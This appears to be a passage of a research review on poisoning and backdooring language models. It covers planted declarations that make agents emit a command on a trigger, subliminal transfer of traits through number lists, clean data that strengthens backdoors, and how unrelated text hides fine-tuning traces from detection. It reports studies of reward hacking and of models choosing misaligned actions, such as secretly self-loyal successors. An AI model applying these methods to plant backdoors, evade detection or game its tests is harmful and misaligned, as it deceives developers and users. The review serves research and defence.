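Average success rose with model size. The amount of training text did not grow with model size, unlike in the gibberish experiments, so more exposure to the planted texts cannot explain the rise. But individual runs varied widely. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents had 32-attempt success rates between 24% and 84%, and one of the smallest agents reached 31%. The team expects much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but has not tested any.

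A developer who tested the models straight after pretraining could have missed the attack. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt success rate was 2.9% before fine-tuning and 55.9% after it. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, although its three runs had ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before fine-tuning. The team attributes the increases to fine-tuning teaching the models the test's conversation format, which they had not yet learned in pretraining, and so enabling them to act on what they had learned earlier. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the average very little.

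Planted behaviour often fades during post-training, as the preferences planted through web comments did. Here, post-training instead taught the model the skill that the attack required. Similarly, a sentence about how agents behave could have no visible effect until a developer trains the model to be an agent.

### Varied documents and low counts

The planted documents repeated the association between trigger and command in different words, across many technical subjects and formats, from forum answers to manual pages. The document counts in the low-dose runs imply an average of about 200 tokens per document, so 0.1% of the corpus would have been about 500,000 documents. Because the wording varied, the results can't show what 500,000 copies of one document would do, let alone 250 copies of one sentence. Earlier experiments on reworded biographies suggest that exact copies would make the rule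 harder for a model to use.

The same estimate does show that each text can be fairly short. A 200-token declaration is eight times as long as the kettle sentence but only about an eighth as long as one of the gibberish documents.

The team also planted fewer declarations with the rare trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model's corpus, using one training run for each amount:

| Share of tokens | Documents | 32 attempts | One attempt |
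|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

A success rate of 1.4% means that 14 of the 1,000 test requests produced the command at least once. The same requests never produced it without the trigger, so the 2,500 documents probably left a weak backdoor. But the lowest amount cannot really work better than one 20 times as large, and the team attributes the reversal to noise between runs.

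Another run suggests that this noise may be large. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 planted documents reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many planted documents averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. The smaller corpus might have helped, because it made the documents' share a quarter of that in the main runs rather than a tenth, but this does not explain why fewer documents did better. Single runs of this kind vary too much to reveal a minimum dose.

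With 250 declarations, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. This is compatible with the finding that 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor, because the declarations contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the gibberish documents, and the agents had to produce an exact command after extensive post-training. The 2,500 declarations contained about 500,000 tokens, which is closer to the gibberish total, but their effect was very weak. This suggests that token count, like document count, is a poor predictor of an attack's success when the behaviours differ this much.

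### Does the model learn a belief?

The team suggests that a model learns a response pattern from demonstrations but a belief from declarations. Clean conversations in post-training can replace the response pattern, but they are unlikely to contradict a stated fact about what the trigger means. The model could then use that fact in a format it had never seen during pretraining.

The experiment did not directly test the explanation that post-training overwrites demonstrations. If it does, demonstrations should work before post-training begins. Success rates at that stage were close to zero, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the test used a conversation format the models had not yet learned. Testing them in one of the formats from the planted conversations would be more informative. There is little sign of overwriting after fine-tuning. With demonstrations and the ordinary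 trigger, the largest model's success rate was 3.3% after fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end of post-training, so any loss must have occurred mostly during fine-tuning.

The declarations also came in more styles than the demonstrations (50 against 20). Every demonstration was a conversation marked up in one of 32 formats, so a model could have learned to connect the command with those formats as well as with the trigger. The declarations put the same association in ordinary prose, without such formats. Greater variety might explain much of the declarations' advantage without any difference between beliefs and patterns.

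The declarations looked nothing like a conversation with an agent, but they also contained the exact command that the agent later had to write. A model could learn that these words tend to follow the trigger in all kinds of text, which would be simpler than forming a belief about how agents should act. Meinke and Evans found a weaker effect when their statements avoided the words used in the test, so shared words may matter here too. Testing declarations that describe the command without spelling it out would help to separate the two possibilities.

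### When examples work better than descriptions

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used similar documents to shape models' values deliberately. The documents discussed how the models were supposed to behave, and were used in midtraining, when a developer continues pretraining on selected text before post-training begins. Models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Statements about behaviour can therefore affect what a model learns from later examples.

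Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far stating a behaviour works without examples in the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models on documents describing either clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules or clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments where both principles lead to the same choice, and tested it on assignments where the choices differ.

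| Midtraining documents for a 12-billion-parameter model | Assignments that followed the charter |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Descriptions of the charter, without worked examples | 37% |
| Descriptions and worked examples in about equal amounts | 65% |

Descriptions alone had an effect of 15 percentage points, and worked examples raised it to 43. This seems to be the opposite of the result with agents. However, the worked examples appeared inside prose documents, while the agents' demonstrations were conversation transcripts. Prose could be the better format for planted text whether it contains a rule or an example. The clerk's task is also harder than the agent's. The agent has to produce one fixed string, but the clerk has to check each crew's qualifications and then compare several measures in a set order, which is hard to learn from a description. No known experiment has tested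 the same behaviour using both statements and examples, each in both prose and conversations.

Larger models also had trouble with rules that appeared in training documents but not in fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the charter raised correct use of those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules instead of giving worked examples. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often as fine-tuning continued.

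The same study suggests that a stated belief may not be enough to guide behaviour. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of the test assignments. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet it answered questions about the charter equally well and was about as likely to say that it preferred rules to profit.

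A model can thus keep the knowledge it gained from documents but stop acting on it. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. The planted rule about the command may have survived because nothing in post-training counteracted it. Most results in both studies come from few training runs, and Baines and colleagues generally used only one per condition.

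### Descriptions of how AI systems behave

The charter documents described the behaviour of AI clerks, and the web already contains many texts about how AI systems behave. These include fiction about machines that turn against people and research on how real systems might deceive their developers.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that agents trained on depictions of AI systems acting against people's wishes could come to behave that way themselves, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment. This would not require a trigger or an attacker.

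Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI removed. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version's data and well in the other's.

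The team then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, about 2,800 of the invented documents described similar scenarios. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

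| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

There is limited evidence that descriptions of bad conduct cause a model to behave badly. Adding such descriptions raised misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. The team could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so the six-point rise might be due to chance. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, so negative portrayals may not account for the whole effect.

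Descriptions of good conduct had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. However, those questions covered similar themes, and the same language model wrote both sets. Each document also described an AI choosing an action and explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so the document was closer to a worked example told as a story than to a bare declaration.

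The difference persisted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, so the effect of a planted description can reverse after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to suppress.

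### Content or timing

These results do not show whether the documents have to be part of pretraining or would work just as well later, in which case their content would matter more than their timing. Tice and colleagues tested part of this by adding 500 million tokens of the documents only in the last 9% of training before post-training, or only in the last 1%. Models trained on the documents throughout received about 5.5 billion tokens of them.

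Before post-training, late documents changed the models' choices more than documents spread throughout training. After post-training, models trained on documents about good conduct throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given them only in the last 1%. The late documents were almost as effective with a tenth of the text. This suggests that content matters more than early timing, but the two groups differed in the amount of text as well as its position. A cleaner test would train a finished chatbot on the same documents and then repeat its post-training.

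It is also unclear how well the effect carries over to realistic use. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI found such effects tended to disappear during training in step-by-step reasoning, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. Tice and colleagues tested only choices between two written options and did not include training in step-by-step reasoning.

These amounts of text are far larger than those in a priming-style attack. Even the late additions were 80,000 times the total length of the 250 kettle sentences. A closer test would replace the warning about the kettle with a sentence of the same length stating that shopping assistants leave the brand off their lists. That sentence would state the behaviour itself, while the warning only shares its subject. No known experiment has planted such a short statement in a large corpus and measured what the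 model then does.

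## When clean text weakens the effect and when it strengthens it

In the cases so far, clean text has either made little difference to a planted behaviour, as with the 250 gibberish documents in pretraining, or weakened it, as with poisoned preference data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean text can also strengthen it. Their planted examples did almost nothing alone, but produced a working backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The full paper, *Homeopathic Learning*, is named after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. It builds on two earlier findings about how much a model can learn from narrow data.

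### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the rest. The training data never mentions cats, but the student may then name cats as its favourite animal far more often than the original model does.

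Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the transfer to the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They found that an instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

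Here $h$ stands for the activations and $x$ for a prompt, and the average is over many prompts. Adding this vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Fine-tuning a student on those numbers gives it a similar vector, so it comes to favour cats too. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while the teacher wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the preference. For some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector directly did not change the model's answers, and those preferences did not transfer to students either.

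Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why subliminal learning rarely works between them. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the model that the developer is about to fine-tune. Anyone can download an open model, but subliminal text on web pages looks like a poor way to attack pretraining, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be copied.

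The method also takes a lot of text, usually tens of thousands of examples according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used 90,000 number lists to transfer a backdoor from a teacher model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student model answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. However, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which an attacker who can only post text could not supply. A version that used only the written lists took 4.5 million of them.

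Dilution at first looked like an easy defence. Clarke and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) nearly stopped the preference from transferring by using a teacher without it to produce 25% of the training data.

### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

Fine-tuning on narrow facts can also change a model's behavior more broadly. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

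The 208 names came from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), so each planted answer was only a few words long. The effect was much broader than in the Outlandish experiments, where a single colour word appeared in descriptions of other things. A model can fit the old names by learning a special rule for birds or by acting as if the year were 1838. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the study suggests that fine-tuning may favour acting as if it were 1838 because a rule for birds alone is more complicated.

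Betley and colleagues also trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and it adopted his persona. When they added a trigger to the 90 examples and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Clean data made the behaviour more specific in that experiment, but it wasn't needed to produce the persona.

### Clean number lists that create a backdoor

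Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with a trigger. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, then had it continue number lists for a user with a particular first name. The same model without this instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or none. A filter removed any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, so the training data contained no German.

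The team then gave each student ten ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the trigger name. A student trained on 5,000 planted lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the trigger name and on none with other names.

Adding data also means more updates, so the team trained other students on planted lists alone for about as many updates:

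| Training data | Updates | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 planted lists, ten passes | About 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 planted lists, many more passes | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 planted lists, ten passes | 7,820 | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean lists, ten passes | 8,210 | 72.0% |
| 50,000 planted and 1 million clean lists, one pass | 8,204 | 84.0% |

Extra updates therefore do not explain the result, though the team did not repeat this control for the smaller mixtures. In the last two rows, ten exposures to each of 5,000 lists worked nearly as well as one exposure to each of 50,000 different lists. So the student did not need repetition, but repeated lists were a good substitute for new ones.

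With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were planted, and fell back to 0% when all were planted. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% with 30% planted and peaked with 35% planted. So the rise and fall seem reliable, but the exact peak does not.

### Birds, reward hacking and handwritten digits

The same pattern appeared without a teacher. Clarke and colleagues attached the trigger name to requests for a bird species and paired these requests with outdated bird names from Audubon's book. The clean requests carried other first names, and their answers were bird names from the same book that are still in use. The team also ran experiments with examples of cheating on a task and with images of handwritten digits.

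| Experiment | Planted data alone | With similar clean data | With similar clean data, but no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers after training on cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird experiment is the closest of these to a short, repeated stimulus. It used 600 planted examples, and in the Qwen runs they all contained the same request. The examples used only 208 outdated names, so each name appeared about three times in the data and about nine times over three passes. However, the surrounding 20,000 examples were also requests for birds.

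Extra updates do not explain the bird result either. With the same amounts of data, a language model used as a scorer counted 77.3% of answers from Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model, as 19th-century. The figure was only 7.7% when the team used 100 planted examples and kept the total amount of data and the number of updates the same. The scorer was lenient, though. A person checked 220 Gemma answers that it had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Most of the others contained old-fashioned fragments.

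The second experiment in the table used reward hacking, in which a model games the test that scores its work instead of doing the task well. The instruction included with the planted examples asked only for a solution that passes the grading script. Developers sometimes add such an "inoculation prompt" so that a model learns to cheat only when told to. Clarke and colleagues asked the students unrelated questions and counted harmful answers, such as telling a relative to do nothing after a child may have swallowed a battery.

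With the inoculation prompt, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Training on the cheating examples alone raised the rate to only 6.7%, but training on a mix with 80% clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Every run had the same number of updates. A developer who tested a model trained only on the cheating examples would therefore have seen little sign of a problem.

In the digit experiment, the team put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7s. They tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which it had always trained on with correct labels. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch taught it to associate the patch with 7 on these digits too. Without those clean images, the classifier already labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7s, but it also labelled 83.5% of the unpatched ones as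 7s. Adding the clean images removed these mistakes.

### Clean data about other subjects

In all of these experiments, the clean data was contrastive, meaning that it differed from the planted data in little except the trigger and the trait. The text around the kettle sentence would mostly be unrelated to it, such as cookery pages and football reports, so the tests with unrelated clean data are more relevant.

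Clarke and colleagues kept 10,000 planted number lists and replaced some or all of the 20,000 clean ones with instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They used either the original model's answers to these instructions or the answers supplied with the dataset.

| Clean number lists | General instructions | Source of the instructions' answers | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
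| 20,000 | 0 | None | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Original model | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Dataset | 10.4% |
| 0 | 20,000 | Original model | 0% |
| 0 | 20,000 | Dataset | 0% |

Doubling the general instructions to 40,000 still gave a rate of 0%, while 40,000 clean number lists gave 46.4%. Unrelated data did not create the backdoor, but it also did not fully prevent the backdoor when some number lists remained. When only 3,333 of the 20,000 clean examples were number lists, the average rate was still 4.4% or 10.0%, depending on the mix of answers.

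The bird persona followed the same rule. When the clean data was general instructions, at most one in 200 of Qwen's answers showed the persona with the trigger present. The persona appeared most often, in 60.1% of answers with the trigger, when the clean data used modern names for the same birds that had outdated names in the planted data. When the clean data used other names from Audubon's book, the rate was 39.8%.

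The result for cheating was less clear, perhaps because the cheating tasks were already varied. General instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, an increase about a third as large as the one from matching tasks. With mathematics problems the rate was 6.0%, slightly below the rate for planted data alone. How unrelated the clean text is, then, is a matter of degree and depends on what the planted examples have in common.

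Unrelated data can also hide a behaviour that the planted examples teach by themselves. In a separate experiment, 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19–25% of Qwen's answers misaligned on all kinds of questions. Adding 30,000 general instructions cut this to 3.4–6.4%, about the level of the original model. But when 6,000 planted examples carried a meaningless tag and the general instructions did not, the model gave misaligned answers to 38.7–43.5% of prompts with the tag and at most 3.6% of the others.

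### How many planted examples are enough

Clean data could not make up for too few planted examples. With 100,000 clean number lists, Clarke and colleagues found that the German backdoor needed about 500 planted ones:

| Planted lists | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The figure of 500 is rough. In two other sets of runs with the same amounts of data and the same batch size, three of the five students that trained on 500 planted lists never answered in German.

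The minimum also seemed to depend on how many planted lists each batch contained. With 500 planted lists among 100,500 and 128 lists per batch, the average was 0.64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 lists contained fewer planted lists on average, and all nine students trained with them stayed at 0%. At a batch size of 128, raising the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the highest rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, about one batch in three contained a planted list.

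However, 1,500 planted lists among 400,000 clean ones, an average of 0.48 planted lists per batch, still gave rates of 42–62%. The effect can therefore persist with fewer than one planted example per batch. In the pretraining run worked out earlier, only about one update in 260 would contain a copy of the stimulus, far fewer than in any of these experiments.

### Why contrast can help

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a small regression model. In the planted lists, the number task and the trigger always appear together, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one goes with the German-speaking teacher. Training may link the teacher's trait to the task, because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than a single name. The student then acts a little like the German-speaking teacher when it continues number lists, but not in conversation. Clean lists contain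 the same task without the trait, so only the trigger can explain the trait.

Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the planted data. Training divides it into a part that depends on the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, and a part that depends on the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$. Leaving out random noise, the fitted values are those that make this sum smallest:

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

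The first term is the error on the $n_p$ planted examples, where the task and the trigger both contribute. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean examples, where only the task is present and the trait should be zero. $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The last two terms penalise any departure from the original model. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties for using the task and the trigger, in units of examples, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task is the larger feature.

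The second and third terms combine into $(a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2$. Clean examples therefore work by raising the price of attributing the trait to the task. Let $r = \theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}$ be the part of the trait that remains unexplained. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{n_p\,r}{c}, \qquad b_{\text{task}} = \frac{n_p\,r}{a + q\,n_c}$$

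The three parts $r$, $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ add up to $\theta$. Dividing $b_{\text{trig}}$ by that total gives $L$, the fraction of the trait that training attaches to the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary conversation contains no number task, so only this fraction can appear there. With $n_p = 5{,}000$ and the paper's illustrative constants, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the division is:

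| Clean examples | Fraction attached to the task | Fraction attached to the trigger, $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 matching ($q = 1$) | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 unrelated ($q = 0$) | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The formula also implies a minimum number of planted examples. However much clean data there is, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.77 for 5,000 planted examples but 0.25 for 500. If nothing distinguishes the planted prompts from the clean ones, the formula has no trigger term, and clean data only counteracts the trait. When the team removed the names from every example, the German rate was 0% in all nine settings. The same reasoning could explain the result of Schrodi and colleagues, if their two teachers' lists came with the same kinds of prompt.

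Measurements of two students' activations support the explanation. Telling the original model to answer in German moved its activations by 736 units at one layer. In a student trained only on 100,000 planted lists, activations moved 100 units in the German direction on prompts with the trigger and 51 on prompts without it, too little to change the student's language. In a student trained on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones, they moved 600 units in the German direction with the trigger. Without the trigger, the shift was almost at right angles to that direction.

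Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis that leaves out batches and the optimiser. It implies that planted examples alone should fail however many there are, but Gemma learned the German backdoor from planted lists alone once there were about 50,000, and answered in German every time with 200,000. The formula also predicts that more data of both kinds should strengthen the effect. But when the number lists came from a misaligned teacher, about 4,700 planted and 95,300 clean lists made 70% of triggered answers misaligned, while 150,000 of each made only 26% misaligned.

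The formula also fits the position of the peak poorly. For a training set of fixed size, it puts the peak at a planted share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 50% when the clean lists match perfectly ($q = 1$). A peak at 30–35% would require $q$ to be only 0.2 or 0.3, even though the clean and planted prompts differed little except in the names.

For the kettle sentence, contrastive clean data would be pages that discuss other brands of kettle without calling them dangerous. A corpus of 300 million web pages would contain many of these, even if none mentions the planted brand. On this account, they would make the model less wary of kettles in general and more likely to connect the danger with the brand. In the formula, many loosely related pages can also have the same effect as a few close matches, since 100 million pages with $q = 0.001$ count as much as 100,000 with $q = 1$. But this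 is a large extrapolation from a formula whose constants are only illustrative, and 40,000 general instructions had no such effect.

### Traces that fade when unrelated text is added

The small German shift in the student that still answered in English suggests that a model's activations can reveal training that its answers do not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

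The team gave these differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. It identified the general subject or purpose for 91% of the models, using at most five test prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, using up to 50 prompts. The differences even revealed a preference for cats that a student model had acquired from number lists.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text on every input. Cancelling this bias made the three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

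Unrelated text removes this advantage, because a model biased towards text about cakes predicts football reports badly. The team mixed web pages from C4 into 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts. Adding one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. When there were as many web pages as documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the documents.

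Adding web pages also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, by varying amounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished with one web page for every ten documents, and belief in the facts fell as well. Two other small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, kept more of their belief as the traces faded. Unrelated text can therefore remove the traces of a planted claim faster than the claim itself. There would be more than a million unrelated pages for every copy of the kettle sentence, so this method is unlikely to find it.

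### Adapters, optimisers and pretraining

Nearly all of the subliminal learning experiments used a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition, or adapter:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

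Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of this method. In their experiments, it was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on text that was the same in every training example. For one student, the standard instruction from its training had in effect become an unintended trigger. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when a test prompt began with that instruction and in 12.9% when it didn't, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

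Clarke and colleagues partly disagree. When they trained all of Gemma's weights on planted and clean lists, all nine students learned the German backdoor. Six lost it completely as training continued, while none of the nine students trained with adapters did. The two groups had different learning rates, so the training method may not fully explain the difference. Pretraining also changes all of a model's weights, so this instability is more relevant to the kettle sentence than the higher success rates with adapters.

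The optimiser also mattered. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning failed with plain gradient descent because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each update. Adam prevents this by scaling each weight's update separately. Clarke and colleagues likewise got no German answers with plain gradient descent, compared with 88–98% with a version of Adam.

Their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used the same first name as the trigger, and they did not check whether similar names would have the same effect. They also did no pretraining. Their regression assumes a penalty that keeps the student close to the model it started from, but pretraining starts from random weights, which have no earlier behaviour to preserve. Reviews of other kettles might still help a model connect the planted warning with one brand, but that would need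 a separate test.
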